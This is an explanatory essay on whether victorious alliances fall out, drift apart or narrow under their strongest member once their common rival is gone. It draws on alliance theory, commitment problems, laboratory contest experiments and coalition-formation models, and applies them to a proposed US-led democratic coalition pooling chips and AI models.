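# What happens to victorious alliances after their common rival is defeated, and what it suggests about a democratic AI coalition

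## What can happen to an alliance after it wins?

States that face a common threat often join forces against it, and each gives up some of its freedom to act alone in return for the others' help. When the threat is gone, they lose the most obvious reason for accepting that limit. The victors may turn on one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Second World War, or they may lose interest and drift apart. They may also stay together, as the United States, Canada and their European allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) did after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Even then, the strongest ally can come to make the decisions while the treaty, headquarters and summits remain.

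Scholars of international relations commonly say that victorious alliances break up. In *Victims of Success?*, the political scientist James W. Davis traces this view through several of the best-known writers on the subject and argues that it became received wisdom with little empirical research behind it. He accepts that wartime alliances sometimes collapse after victory, but disputes how regularly they do so, and why. His test, however, is whether the allies fell out, which doesn't distinguish a coalition that held together because its leader had taken charge from one that held together by consent.

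The difference matters for artificial intelligence because some people propose that a group of democracies, led by the United States, should pool chips, computing power and AI models to win the race for advanced AI. If the group gained a lead so large that no rival could resist it, whether that was a good result would depend a great deal on whether all the members decided how to use the lead, or only the one with most of the technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) states, "Coalitions only last so long as their threat does." It proposes a different coalition, which the United States and China would probably lead and which would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It supports its case with examples of rivals who joined forces, but does not examine how long they stayed together or who was in charge by the end.

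### Terms

Scholars define *alliance* in different ways. *Alliances*, John Duffield's 2012 survey of the literature, contrasts broad definitions with a narrower one. The broad definitions cover almost any security cooperation between states, including promises not to attack one another, to stay neutral, or to consult in a crisis. The narrower one requires a formal agreement between states to help one another militarily against some outside party, such as the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO. Duffield adds that states also use alliances to manage and constrain their partners, but he treats this as a secondary function that presupposes an outside threat. If he is right, the restraint that allies exercise over one another is partly a by-product of an agreement directed at an outside party.

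A *war-winning coalition* is the group of states that fought on the winning side of a war, whether or not a treaty bound them, such as the states that defeated Germany and Japan in 1945. In *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, Scott Wolford treats a coalition as an arrangement for one particular crisis, for which a treaty of alliance is neither necessary nor sufficient. A coalition's dispersal after victory therefore may not count as a break-up, because its members may have done everything they undertook to do, whereas allies who abandon a standing treaty have given up a promise about the future.

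*Cohesion* is the degree to which allies keep acting together and honouring their commitments to one another. For example, NATO members invoked their treaty's mutual-defence clause on behalf of the United States within 24 hours of the attacks of September 11, 2001 (Leo Michel, Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI, 2024).

A *mutual check* is a power that lets one ally stop or limit what another does. NATO's consensus rule is one. NATO describes all its decisions as made by common consent, so a single member can block a decision in the alliance's name. A check can also be a clause that requires an ally's consent to a particular act, or it can exist without any written rule. Wolford describes military cooperation as a transaction in which partners want compensation for the burdens and risks they take on, which may be money, a share of the spoils or a say over strategy. An ally whose troops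 or bases the others need can therefore bargain for influence and withhold its help if it gets none. This influence lasts as long as the others need that help, and they may well need it less once the enemy is gone.

The *leading member* is the ally with the largest share of the coalition's power, as the United States is in NATO.

A *commitment problem* arises when nobody can believe a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and no one can enforce it. An alliance's leading member has this problem if it offers its allies a permanent say in return for wartime help but will not need them after the war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces such problems to the absence of any authority above states and shows that they can lead to war when there are large, rapid shifts in power.

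In his simplest model, two states divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but the fighting destroys a fraction *d*. A state that would win with probability *p* can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and it will accept no less in peace. If *d* is 0.1 (an illustrative figure) and the states are evenly matched, each can expect 0.45 from fighting, so an even split satisfies both. If one state then grows until it would win with probability 0.8, it will demand at least 0.72, which leaves the other with at most 0.28. The state that expects to become weaker would gladly keep the even split if it could hold its partner to it. Because it can't, it may prefer to fight at once, while it can still expect 0.45, if it cares enough about the long run. Both states would have done better with an enforceable promise. A promise to keep consulting one's allies has the same weakness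 as a promise about territory, whether or not anyone would go to war over it.

### Four outcomes

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), a study of the settlements that followed major wars, describes three choices open to the leading member of a winning alliance. Victory gives that state a "windfall" of power, which it can use to dominate the other states or to try to build a lasting order that they will accept. It can also abandon them. An attempt to dominate ends in conflict if the others resist and in obedience if they do not. That makes four possible outcomes, which differ in whether the allies still act together and whether the weaker ones can still restrain the strongest.

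| Outcome | Do the allies still act together? | Can the others still stop the leading member? |
|---|---|---|
| The victors fight | No | Only as opponents, by threat or force |
| They drift apart | Less and less | Seldom, since each goes its own way |
| They stay together and restrain one another | Yes | Yes |
| They stay together under the leading member's control | Yes | No |

In the first row, former allies have fallen out if they arm, ally or fight against one another. Ordinary disagreement, however bitter, does not count, because allies often quarrel even while they are winning a war together.

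Allies can drift apart without becoming hostile. Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, names three common causes of collapse: the members come to see the threat differently, they find other ways to protect themselves, or they begin to doubt that their partners are reliable. Davis mentions that states may also leave, with or without formally ending the treaty, once an alliance has done its job and its burdens outweigh its benefits. Kenneth Waltz, a leading balance-of-power theorist, called NATO "a disappearing thing" in a passage that Davis quotes, and added that its name might linger on.

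Ikenberry focuses mainly on the third outcome. He calls an international order "constitutional" to the extent that its institutions limit what a state can do with a momentary advantage, much as a constitution limits what a party can do after it wins an election. He argues that the strongest state accepts such limits as part of an exchange. Weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or desert them, so they will not commit to the order unless the leader also restrains itself to some degree. In return, the leader locks in, at the height of its power, an order that suits it and may outlast its advantage. He expects democracies to manage this better than other states, partly because their institutions bind them more firmly and partly because their open politics give foreigners "voice opportunities", or chances to be heard before the leader decides. He also concedes that after 1945 the United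 States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free of limits as possible.

Ikenberry holds that a larger gap in power after a war makes a binding settlement easier to reach, because the leader is strong enough to give up short-term gains and the others are more anxious for reassurance. But Powell argues that a large and rapid shift in power makes promises hard to believe. The two positions are compatible only if institutions do some of the enforcing, so that the leader would lose more by breaking the rules later than by keeping them. Much of the disagreement about what victors do is about whether institutions between states can ever be that strong.

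In the fourth outcome, the alliance survives but loses its checks. Ikenberry calls this kind of order "hegemonic", meaning that one dominant state holds the others in place with inducements and threats. According to The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?*, a commentary on Walt's views, Walt considers ties that depend on a dominant ally paying or coercing the others weaker than common interests or shared culture, and expects them to last only as long as the transaction. His claim is about cohesion, so it gives the junior members little comfort in the meantime, and it assumes that they will have somewhere else to go when the payments stop.

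This kind of control can develop gradually, without any ally violating the treaty. In a process that may be called *narrowing*, real decisions pass from all the allies to a few of them, or to the leading member alone, while the alliance continues in name.

### Telling restraint from control

The third and fourth outcomes can look identical from outside. In both, the treaty stays in force, the allies meet, no member arms against another, and the communiqués announce agreement. NATO's procedures show how little such announcements reveal. NATO has no voting procedure. When governments have not settled their positions by the time of a meeting, the chair may circulate a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal stands unless a member objects in writing. FOI's memo calls this the "silence procedure" and notes that most of the deciding happens before an issue reaches the council of members, and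 that by tradition NATO does not name the countries that object. So an observer who sees a long run of silent approvals cannot tell whether the leading member scaled back its proposals until the others could accept them, or whether the others gave in. A country may even stay silent without agreeing, as Greece did when it let the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo go ahead although polls showed 95 percent of Greeks opposed to it.

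The two outcomes differ in whether a junior member can still stop something the leading member wants. One successful refusal is better evidence of a mutual check than any number of unanimous declarations. A refusal counts only if the leader wanted the thing and it then either did not happen or happened in a form that the refusal changed.

For a veto to be effective, the blocked action must also not happen by another route. In 2003 France, Germany and Belgium blocked a Turkish request for defence planning on the eve of the Iraq war, and the allies got round this by moving the request to a committee on which France did not sit. FOI also notes that governments took critical decisions about the war in Afghanistan outside NATO, especially in Washington. A veto over joint action does not stop the leading member from acting alone or with a few willing partners. If the leader can get what it wants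 that way, the veto mostly just prevents the action from being taken in the alliance's name.

Two other arrangements resemble a mutual check but do not amount to one. First, a junior member may have the right to stay out of an operation. Greece did not join the combat missions over Kosovo, and no NATO member has to take part in an operation merely because it let the operation go ahead. This right protects the junior member's own soldiers, but it limits the leader only if the leader needs those soldiers. Second, a junior member may have what Ikenberry calls voice opportunities. A government that can always get a hearing in the leader's capital may have considerable influence, but the leader can listen and still proceed.

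The test can also mislead in the opposite direction. A leader that expects a refusal may never make the proposal, so the record contains no refusals because the check works. The lack of successful vetoes is therefore weak evidence that the leader controls its allies. Plans that the leader dropped or rewrote after sounding out its allies would be stronger evidence of whether they can restrain it, but such plans often become public only when governments open their archives, if they do.

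### Three ways a rival can disappear

Most theories of what victors do are based on wars. Ikenberry singles out 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945, all years when a war ended. When allies beat a rival in war, the old order has collapsed, power has shifted suddenly, and the victors have to settle things between them at once. They may have territory to divide and a defeated country to occupy. They can quarrel over any of these tasks, but each is also a chance to write new rules while the leading member's advantage is large and the others want assurances.

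A rival can also collapse from within, as the Soviet Union did. The winning side then has no conquered territory to divide and its institutions are intact, so it can keep its old arrangements instead of negotiating new ones. Some of the danger may also remain. Duffield counts the threat from Russia, with its nuclear arsenal and uncertain intentions, among the reasons NATO survived. Waltz nonetheless expected the same loosening as after a war. In another passage that Davis quotes, he argues that if one of two opposing coalitions weakens, perhaps through political disorder in a member state, the other will become less united.

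The allies may instead only outpace their rival, which keeps its government and army but falls too far behind to compete. Such a victory has no date or peace conference, and the allies may disagree about whether they have won. Duffield explains that threat depends on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as total power. An outpaced rival that is nearby and hostile can therefore keep frightening some allies long after others have stopped worrying. A leading member that wants its partners to keep following it also has a reason to insist that the danger persists.

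Whether victorious allies stay at peace with each other may depend on how much strength their rival keeps. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, found that shifts of power inside a war-winning coalition are associated with a higher risk of war between the former partners, but only when the defeated side is not too powerful. A common enemy that is still dangerous makes the partners' promises to one another more credible. The finding is about cohesion and doesn't show whether weaker partners keep any check on the strongest, and it covers only rivals that had lost a war. If the same reasoning holds for a rival that has merely fallen behind, a coalition ahead in AI would have a reason to stay together while its rival could still harm it, but would lose that reason as its lead became decisive.

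## Why would allies fall out once the enemy is gone?

Political scientists and economists give three main reasons why victory might turn allies against one another. A coalition that has beaten everyone has nobody left to gain from, the strongest remaining states become the main threats to one another, and the winners have spoils to quarrel over. All three arguments are about whether an alliance holds together, and they leave open who makes its decisions if it does.

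### A coalition with nobody left to beat

William Riker, a political scientist who helped bring game theory into the study of politics, made the first argument in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He considered zero-sum contests, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. His size principle holds that well-informed players in such a contest will build a coalition just large enough to win, because each extra member takes a share of the winnings and leaves fewer losers to take them from.

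Suppose there are five equally strong states, and any three of them can defeat the other two and take 30 from each. The three winners share 60, or 20 apiece. If a fourth state joins, only one loser remains, and the four winners share 30, or 7.5 apiece. A coalition of all five has nobody to take from, so its members gain nothing.

Total victory can put the winners in the same position as that coalition of five. If three states destroy the other two as independent powers, the three that remain are a coalition of everyone. Any two of them could gain at the expense of the third, so Riker expected such coalitions to break up. He cited the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars and of both world wars as examples.

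The argument depends on the contest staying zero-sum after the war. If the three survivors each gain from trading with one another, or from guarding together against a new enemy, a coalition of all three is worth keeping because pushing a member out would lose some of those gains. The argument also requires the losers to drop out. A defeated state that keeps its army, or soon rebuilds it, is still a player, so the winners may still want the votes, troops or bases of a partner they could otherwise do without. Riker himself allowed for a third exception. Players who are unsure how much strength they need, such as victors who can't tell whether their enemy will recover, will build a larger coalition than necessary as insurance.

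Even where none of these exceptions applies, Riker's principle predicts only that the coalition will shrink. The remaining members may attack the one they exclude, leave it out of their next alliance, or keep it in the treaty but make decisions without it. In the last case, the coalition would narrow without the allies falling out. Which members the others could safely exclude depends on each member's strength, and later game theorists have modelled that question separately.

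### The strongest survivors

The second argument is about security. According to balance-of-power theory, states have no authority above them, so they tend to combine against any state that might dominate the rest. Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Once the allies have removed the most dangerous state, the next most dangerous is likely to be one of them.

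Suppose three states have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. The second and third ally against the first and defeat it with a combined strength of 60 against 40. The third state is now weaker than its former partner, and the only other state it could turn to is the one it just helped defeat. This is one reason victors sometimes help a beaten enemy recover. The second state can anticipate this, and its partner's new friendship with the old enemy gives it a reason to arm.

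Robert Jervis, another American theorist of international politics, accepted much of this logic but thought that a great war could suspend it for a time. In *From Balance to Concert* (1985), he argued that the states that defeat a would-be conqueror often keep cooperating because they formed unusual bonds during the war, dread another one, and still fear the state they beat. He expected the cooperation to decay as those conditions faded. On this view, the balance of power better explains why victors eventually fall out than why they would do so at once.

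The argument also assumes that the allies fear each other's strength, but they may not if the stronger state is distant or seems friendly. The weaker victors must also be able to act on their fear. If the strengths after the war are 70, 15 and 15, the two smaller states cannot balance the largest even together. They may follow it despite great fear because they have no better choice.

### Dividing the spoils

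Victors may also have gains to divide, such as territory, reparations or markets. Britain and France cooperated on economic matters for most of the First World War. As victory became certain, they stopped cooperating and turned into the main competitors for compensation from Germany. The 2010 working paper that became Ke, Konrad and Morath's *Brothers in Arms* (2013) cites Robert Bunselmeyer's history of British economic aims in the war on this.

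A simple calculation shows what such a quarrel costs. Suppose two victors have won a prize worth 100. If they share it peacefully and equally, each gets 50. If they fight, suppose the fight works like a lottery in which effort buys tickets. Each side's chance of winning the whole prize equals its share of the total effort, and neither side gets its effort back. Economists call this a lottery contest. A victor that spends *x* against a partner that spends *y* can expect to end up with

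100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

If the partner spends 25, the best reply is also to spend 25. That gives an even chance of the prize, worth 50, minus the 25 spent, which leaves 25. Spending 30 would leave 24.5, and spending 20 would leave 24.4. Both victors would be better off if they both held back. If each spent only 10, each could expect 40, but either one could then expect about 47 by spending 22 instead.

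So the expected quarrel halves what victory is worth to each ally, from 50 to 25. In theory, this should weaken the alliance while it is still fighting the common enemy. In the working paper, Ke and colleagues calculate this effect for two allies facing a single enemy in the same kind of lottery. Allies who will share the prize peacefully should spend about 11 between them against the enemy's 22, giving them a one-in-three chance of winning. They spend so little partly because each will get only half the prize, and partly because each would rather let the other spend. If they expect to fight each other afterwards, they should spend 4 between them against the enemy's 16, and their chance falls to one in five.

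With the same numbers, though, both victors lose by fighting. Even one offered only 30 should accept, because a fight is worth 25, so something else must stop them from settling. It may be the commitment problem Powell described, or one victor may be willing to lose money to avoid having less than the other. Waltz thought insecure states do reason this way, asking who will gain more rather than whether both will gain.

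For allies to fall out, there must also be something to divide, and fighting must not do too much damage. In the lottery contest, the rivals waste effort but the prize stays whole, whereas a war between victors could destroy much of what they were fighting over. Smith, Houser and colleagues modelled conflicts in *The Costs of Conflict* in which the destruction grows with how much the two sides have invested in arms. Fighting then does more damage, and their models predict more cooperation.

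The calculation changes if the victors are not equals. Suppose each unit of one side's effort counts for four times as much as the other's. Each side then spends 16, the stronger expects a net 64 from a fight, and the weaker expects 4. The stronger victor would refuse an even split, while the weaker would accept anything above 4. They could still avoid a fight by dividing the prize 80 to 20, for example. This would count as staying together, but on terms that favor the stronger side.

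### Former partners in the laboratory

In an experiment reported in 2010, the economists Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath tested the spoils argument on 240 students at a university in Munich. Two players formed an alliance against a single player to compete for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. Each player spent between 0 and 250 tokens, which they lost whatever the result. A spin of an on-screen wheel, divided in proportion to the two sides' spending, then decided the winner.

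The experiment had four versions. In the first, allies split the prize evenly if they won. In the second, they had to fight each other for all of it in another lottery contest. The third repeated the even split with a prize of 900 tokens to check that the students responded to money, and their spending roughly doubled. In the fourth, pairs of students who had never been allies fought the two-player contest for 450 tokens, which allowed a comparison between former partners and strangers. Every student played 12 rounds in a fixed role. The computer reshuffled partners and opponents at random each round, and nobody could communicate.

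The 2010 results went against the theory. In the later rounds, allies who would share the prize peacefully each spent about 74 tokens and their lone enemy spent about 137, so the two allies together roughly matched the enemy. The theory predicted that they would spend half as much. Allies who knew they would have to fight each other spent almost the same as those who would share, and the small difference could easily be chance. In the fight between victors, former partners spent about 172 tokens each and strangers about 180, a difference that was also not statistically significant. The theory predicted 112.5 for both.

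The published article, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), reports different findings on both points. Former partners fought harder than strangers, and the prospect of that fight reduced the allies' effort against their common enemy. *Once the conflict is over* (2012), a summary from the researchers' own organisation, the Max Planck Society, adds that allies who would share peacefully together spent only half as much as the lone player. Allies who expected to quarrel spent even less.

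The findings changed between two versions of the paper. In January 2011, *Brothers in arms* (2011) stated that the coming quarrel did not discourage effort against the enemy. By a 2012 conference, Konrad, Ke and Morath (2012) were presenting the opposite result, most likely because they had run new sessions or altered the game. A new statistical method can change whether a difference counts as significant, but it could hardly explain why two allies matched their enemy's spending in one version and spent half as much as the enemy in the other. The 2010 comparison with strangers could also easily have missed a moderate difference, because it used a single session of 24 strangers divided into six groups, and only the groups count as independent observations.

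The 2013 findings deserve more weight because they replaced the earlier ones and were peer-reviewed. The researchers' next experiment also gives some support to the finding on effort. The finding that former partners fight harder than strangers is less certain, because the next experiment had no strangers to compare them with. Neither version found that fighting side by side made the victors spend significantly less against each other. In the 2010 questionnaire, 37.5 percent of former partners said they had tried to keep spending low for both players' sake, compared with 17 percent of strangers, but their spending hardly reflected this.

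### Unequal shares and promises of peace

The first experiment required victors either to share or to fight, with no choice between them. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let them choose in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, later published in a journal as Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015). This time, 282 students each played 24 rounds for the same prize of 450. After a victory, each ally chose either to split the prize or to fight for all of it. If only one chose to fight, the fight went ahead nine times out of ten.

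In the basic version, the peaceful split was equal. In the second, it was 70 to 30, and the allies learned who would get the larger share only after they had won. The other two versions kept the equal split but required each ally to declare, before facing the enemy, whether they meant to share or to fight. The declarations weren't binding, and were shown only to the experimenters in one version and to all the players in the other.

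| Version | Allies who chose to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 split | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, private declaration | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, public declaration | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Players who cared only about money should never have fought. A 30 percent share was worth 135 tokens, while a fight would have yielded an average of 112.5 if both players spent what the theory predicts. Victors who fought actually spent an average of 165 tokens each, which left them with 60 on average. Even so, allies who had drawn the smaller share were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than allies with an equal split, while those with the larger share were about 11 points less likely. The prospect of an unequal split also seems to have weakened the alliance before the enemy was defeated. Allies in this version each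 spent an estimated 17 tokens less against the enemy than allies in the basic version, who spent about 54.

Ke and colleagues suggest that the students cared about both how much they earned and how they did relative to their partner. This resembles Waltz's claim about insecure states, although it doesn't show that governments behave the same way. The two victors were always equally strong in the fight between them, so the 70/30 split was both unequal and out of line with their power, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A weak ally might accept 30 percent because it would expect to do worse by fighting, but an ally that is as strong as its partner, or soon will be, has less reason to accept it.

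Victorious alliances fought about as often with declarations as without them, even though 89 percent of allies said they would share when declarations were public and 81 percent did when they were private. Some of the public promises were probably tactical, since 69 percent of the players who broke a public declaration had promised to share and then fought. When declarations were private, most of the players who changed their minds had said they would fight and then shared.

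By contrast, players whose partner had publicly declared an intention to fight spent about 31 tokens less against the common enemy. They had reason to believe the threat, because a player had little to gain by making it falsely. A promise of peace gave them little information, because both sincere and deceptive partners would make one.

Resentment over the burden of the war mattered too. The more a player had spent against the enemy compared with their partner, the more likely they were to choose a fight afterwards, by roughly 10 percentage points for a gap of 100 tokens. Allies whose contributions had been more unequal also spent more on fighting each other. In their first paper, Ke and colleagues quote a similar grievance from the Second World War. According to the political scientist Harvey Starr, the Soviets felt that their Western allies had shifted the war's loss of life onto them by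 delaying a second front.

### From students to states

Laboratory experiments are useful here because nobody can assign real states to alliances at random. Governments choose their partners and sign pacts because of the conflicts they expect. If two states sign a non-aggression pact and then stay at peace, the pact may have restrained them, or they may have signed it because neither meant to attack. In the Munich experiment, the researchers decided who was allied with whom, how the prize would be split and whether anyone made a promise. They can therefore be fairly confident that the unequal split caused the rise in fighting from 24 to 54.5 percent.

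The percentages themselves are much less informative. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews this kind of experiment and reports that in 30 studies of contests between individuals, median spending was 72 percent above the theoretical prediction. People may overspend because they enjoy winning for its own sake, make mistakes, or want to beat the other player. Most of the theory's predictions about what raises or lowers effort still hold up. So the Munich results are some evidence that an unfair division makes a quarrel more likely, but the 24 percent is not an estimate of how often victorious states go to war.

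The experiments also left out much that might keep states at peace. The students were anonymous, risked only a few euros, and could not negotiate a different split or discuss disputes. Because the computer kept changing their partners, they had little chance to build a reputation or punish a particular person for breaking a promise. States deal with the same neighbours for generations, and one that betrays an ally may lose trade, bases and future partners. Sheremeta finds that communication, leadership and punishing members who don't contribute can all help groups cooperate, and the Munich experiments had none of these. These differences may make real victors less quarrelsome than the students.

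There is also reason to think the opposite, because states are groups, and Sheremeta notes that overspending is much greater in contests between groups than between individuals. It is unclear how far these effects offset one another, and more experiments with students could not settle it.

The experiments' most important limitation for the question of mutual checks is that the victors were equals and neither could veto a particular action by the other, though either could start a fight. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether a junior ally can restrain a much stronger one. They do give a reason to doubt promises that can be made freely and broken without penalty, but none of them included the kind of binding institution on which Ikenberry's case for lasting restraint depends.

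## When can the strongest victor push the others aside?

Unlike the student victors in Munich, real victors are seldom equally strong. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled partners of unequal strength. They had dictatorships in mind, where members of a ruling group can purge one another and no court will stop them. States have no court above them either, so the model also applies, with some adjustments, to allies after a victory. It shows when a strong ally could push weaker ones aside, and why the weaker ones may be safer while their enemy survives.

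### The model

Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power, and the group has a prize to divide. Any subgroup can expel the rest if it holds more than a fraction α of the group's total power, where α is at least one half. Expelled members lose their power permanently and get none of the prize. The remaining members can then expel some of their own by the same rule, until no one else is expelled. The survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power. Promises are not binding, so two members who agree to expel a third cannot guarantee that they will spare each other afterward.

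Each member wants above all to survive. It also wants the other survivors to have as little power as possible, because that makes its own share of the prize larger. A member with power 4 gets a third of the prize if the coalition's total power is 12, but only a quarter if the total is 16.

In a *self-enforcing coalition*, no subgroup is both able and willing to push the others out. A subgroup is able to do so if it has more than the fraction α of the coalition's power. It is willing only if its members would be safe from one another afterwards, which means that the subgroup must itself be self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, one has to apply it to the smallest groups first and work upwards:

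- A single member is always self-enforcing, since it has nobody to expel.
- A larger coalition *X* is self-enforcing unless it contains a smaller coalition *Y* that is itself self-enforcing and has γ(*Y*) > α × γ(*X*), where γ stands for a coalition's total power.

If α is one half, two unequal members are never safe together. Even if their powers are 51 and 49, the stronger one has more than half, so it can expel the other and keep the whole prize.

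Three members can be safe if none of them outweighs the other two combined. Suppose members A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None of them can take the prize alone. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. So if C proposes expelling A, B should refuse. A can be safe even if its partners aren't loyal to it, as long as they distrust each other. If C's power were 8 instead, C could expel both of the others at once.

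A coalition can stay larger than it needs to be to win, contrary to Riker's size principle. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows that a group of nearly equal members is stable only if its size is 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each number is one more than double the last. In a group of five, any three members can expel the other two and then remain stable as a group of three. In a group of seven, it takes at least four members to expel the rest, and the remaining group of four, five or six would break up again, so nobody has a reason to start.

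Sometimes more than one subgroup could expel the rest, and its members would then be safe from one another. In the 2008 paper's model, the qualifying subgroup with the least total power prevails. Any two subgroups that each hold more than half the power have at least one member in common, and that member prefers the less powerful subgroup because its own share is larger there. If no subgroup qualifies, everyone stays. When all members look ahead, they reach the final coalition in at most one round of expulsions.

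### How a rival can protect the allies

One of the paper's examples has five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, and α is again one half. Suppose the member with power 20 leads an alliance, the member with power 10 is its rival, and the other three are junior allies. Total power is 42, so a subgroup needs more than 21 to expel the rest.

The leader cannot push the others aside alone, because the other four have 22 between them. Those four could expel the leader, but the three allies could then expel the rival, by 12 to 10, and be safe as a trio. The rival should therefore refuse to take part. The leader could also win with the help of some of the others, but it would outweigh its partners combined in any such group and could expel them next. Those partners should refuse too, so all five remain.

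If the rival disappears, the leader has 20 of the remaining 32 and can take everything. The selection rule gives the same result because the three allies together have only 12, which is too little, and any group that includes the leader is unsafe for its other members. Only the leader alone qualifies. Allies who look ahead would therefore refuse to help remove the rival.

But all three allies would have to refuse. The leader and the weakest ally together have 23 of the original 42, enough to expel the rival and the other two allies. So one short-sighted ally could ruin both itself and the others.

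The allies also protect one another. If even the ally with 3 left, the leader would have 20 of the remaining 39 and could rule alone. The others outweigh the leader only while the rival's power is above 8, so a rival that had fallen behind could stop protecting the allies while it was still dangerous.

The result is different if the allies are more evenly matched. Suppose three allies with powers of 4, 5 and 7 face a rival with power 10. Total power is 26, so a group needs more than 13 to expel the rest.

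| Subgroup able to expel the rest | Combined power | Would its members be safe from one another? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 16 | Yes |
| 4, 7 and 10 | 21 | Yes |
| 5, 7 and 10 | 22 | Yes |
| 4, 5 and 10 | 19 | No, the 10 outweighs the other two |
| The 10 and any one ally | 14 to 17 | No, the 10 outweighs its partner |

Three subgroups qualify, and the selection rule favours the one made up of the three allies because it has the least combined power. Each ally also gets its largest share of the prize this way. The ally with power 7, for instance, gets 44 percent with the other two allies but at most 33 percent in a trio with the rival. The allies can expel the rival safely because the strongest of them cannot outweigh the other two, with powers 4 and 5, together.

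This lasts only while the members' relative power stays about the same. If the member with 7 units of power grows to 10 and the others do not grow, it has 10 of 19 units and can push them both aside. Before that happens, the other two have 9 of 16 units between them, which is enough to expel it. But that would leave the member with 4 units alone with the member with 5, so the weakest member may have nothing to gain by acting even if it sees the danger coming.

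Before helping to defeat a rival, a junior ally should ask whether the leader would then be stronger than all its partners combined, or might become so later. For a democratic AI coalition, the answer would depend on how chips, computing power and models were distributed among the members.

The evidence for the model comes from politics inside countries. Egorov and Sonin report that the original paper used the five-member example to describe the struggle to succeed Stalin. Stalin had a power of 20, his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, had 10, and Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin were the other three members. After Stalin died in 1953, those three removed Beria, as the model predicts. But nobody can measure such powers independently, so the example illustrates the model without testing it. By 1958 Khrushchev had pushed both Malenkov and Bulganin out of the premiership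 and taken it himself, which fits the model only if his power had grown.

Somewhat better evidence comes from research on African governments, which Egorov and Sonin cite in support of the model. Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi found that ruling coalitions were relatively large and represented ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This pattern would arise if partners were afraid to start a purge, but also if leaders shared power to prevent rebellion.

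### Why a higher threshold can hurt the weak

Requiring more than a bare majority of power to expel a member makes weak members safer if the threshold is high enough, but a moderate increase can make them less safe.

If α rises from one half to three fifths in the same trio, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest member can no longer expel the middle one once they are a pair, because it has only about 56 percent of their combined power. The middle member then no longer has a reason to protect the weakest. It can safely join the strongest to expel the weakest, since together they have 75 percent of the trio's power.

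At a threshold of 65 percent, the member with power 4 is expelled. The member with power 3 is now safe alongside the member with power 5, since together they hold 67 percent of the power. The strongest member prefers the weaker partner because it can keep more of the prize. At a threshold of 75 percent or more, no subgroup can expel anyone.

The same thing can happen when there is a dominant leader. Suppose the rival has gone, leaving the leader with 20 and the allies with 3, 4 and 5. With a two-thirds threshold, all four stay together. The leader has only 62.5 percent of the total, so it needs help to expel anyone. The allies won't help, because if any one of them left, the leader's share would rise above two thirds and it could expel the others. With a 70 percent threshold, however, the leader can expel the ally with 3 with the help of the other two. They would be safe afterward, because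 the leader would then have only about 69 percent.

A unanimity rule protects every member if the strong ones obey it. In the model, α is how large an advantage a group needs in practice to get its way, whatever the treaty requires. NATO's consensus rule therefore doesn't raise α for anything the United States can do alone.

### Which assumptions hold among democracies?

The model assumes that the stronger members lose nothing by expelling others, that expelled members never return, that no institution protects them and that no outside power can help them. The first assumption looks far-fetched if expulsion means conquest, since democracies are unlikely to destroy one another. But Egorov and Sonin note that the stronger members may simply strip the others of power. In an alliance this would amount to narrowing, and the leader may lose very little by it.

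The leader loses more by pushing its allies aside if it still needs what they provide. In the example above, the leader has 62.5 percent of the power, so it gets 62.5 percent of the prize if the allies stay and could gain another 37.5 percent by pushing them aside. If doing so destroyed more than 37.5 percent of the prize, through lost trade, bases or expertise, the leader would do better to keep them. The allies lose this protection if the leader needed their help only to win. The protection may also cover only some of them. If the leader cannot do without two allies, those two have less to fear from it and less reason to defend a third.

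In the real world, expelled members can return, and outside powers can take their side. A state that loses its say in an alliance still has its economy and its armed forces. In the example, the three junior allies could again outweigh the leader if they found a partner with power above 8, such as a neutral country or the old rival once it recovered. That prospect may restrain the leader. This is consistent with Phillips and Wolford's finding that partners' promises are more credible while their defeated enemy remains fairly strong.

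Democracies may not be willing to use this protection, however. The model treats every expelled member as getting nothing, regardless of who expelled it, but a small democracy might much prefer having no say under a friendly democratic leader to living under threat from an authoritarian rival. It could then reasonably help remove the rival, even knowing it would lose its influence, and it would be slow to turn to that rival for help later. If the coalition's lead in AI were decisive, no outside power would be strong enough to help, so this assumption would be close to true.

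The lack of institutions is harder to judge. Egorov and Sonin call a complete absence of commitment an extreme case, and contrast it with democracies, which have independent courts and established procedures. But these institutions work inside countries. A court may stop a president from breaking domestic law, but it will protect a foreign ally's veto only if domestic law makes that veto binding, and a legislature can usually change that law.

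A check can sometimes survive without a court. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson that Egorov and Sonin describe, supporters cannot be sure a leader will reward them unless he accepts limits on his authority, so they support him only if he keeps to those limits. This resembles Ikenberry's exchange between a leading state and its allies. It works as long as the leader expects to need his supporters again, and a leading state may not expect that once its alliance has beaten its only serious rival.

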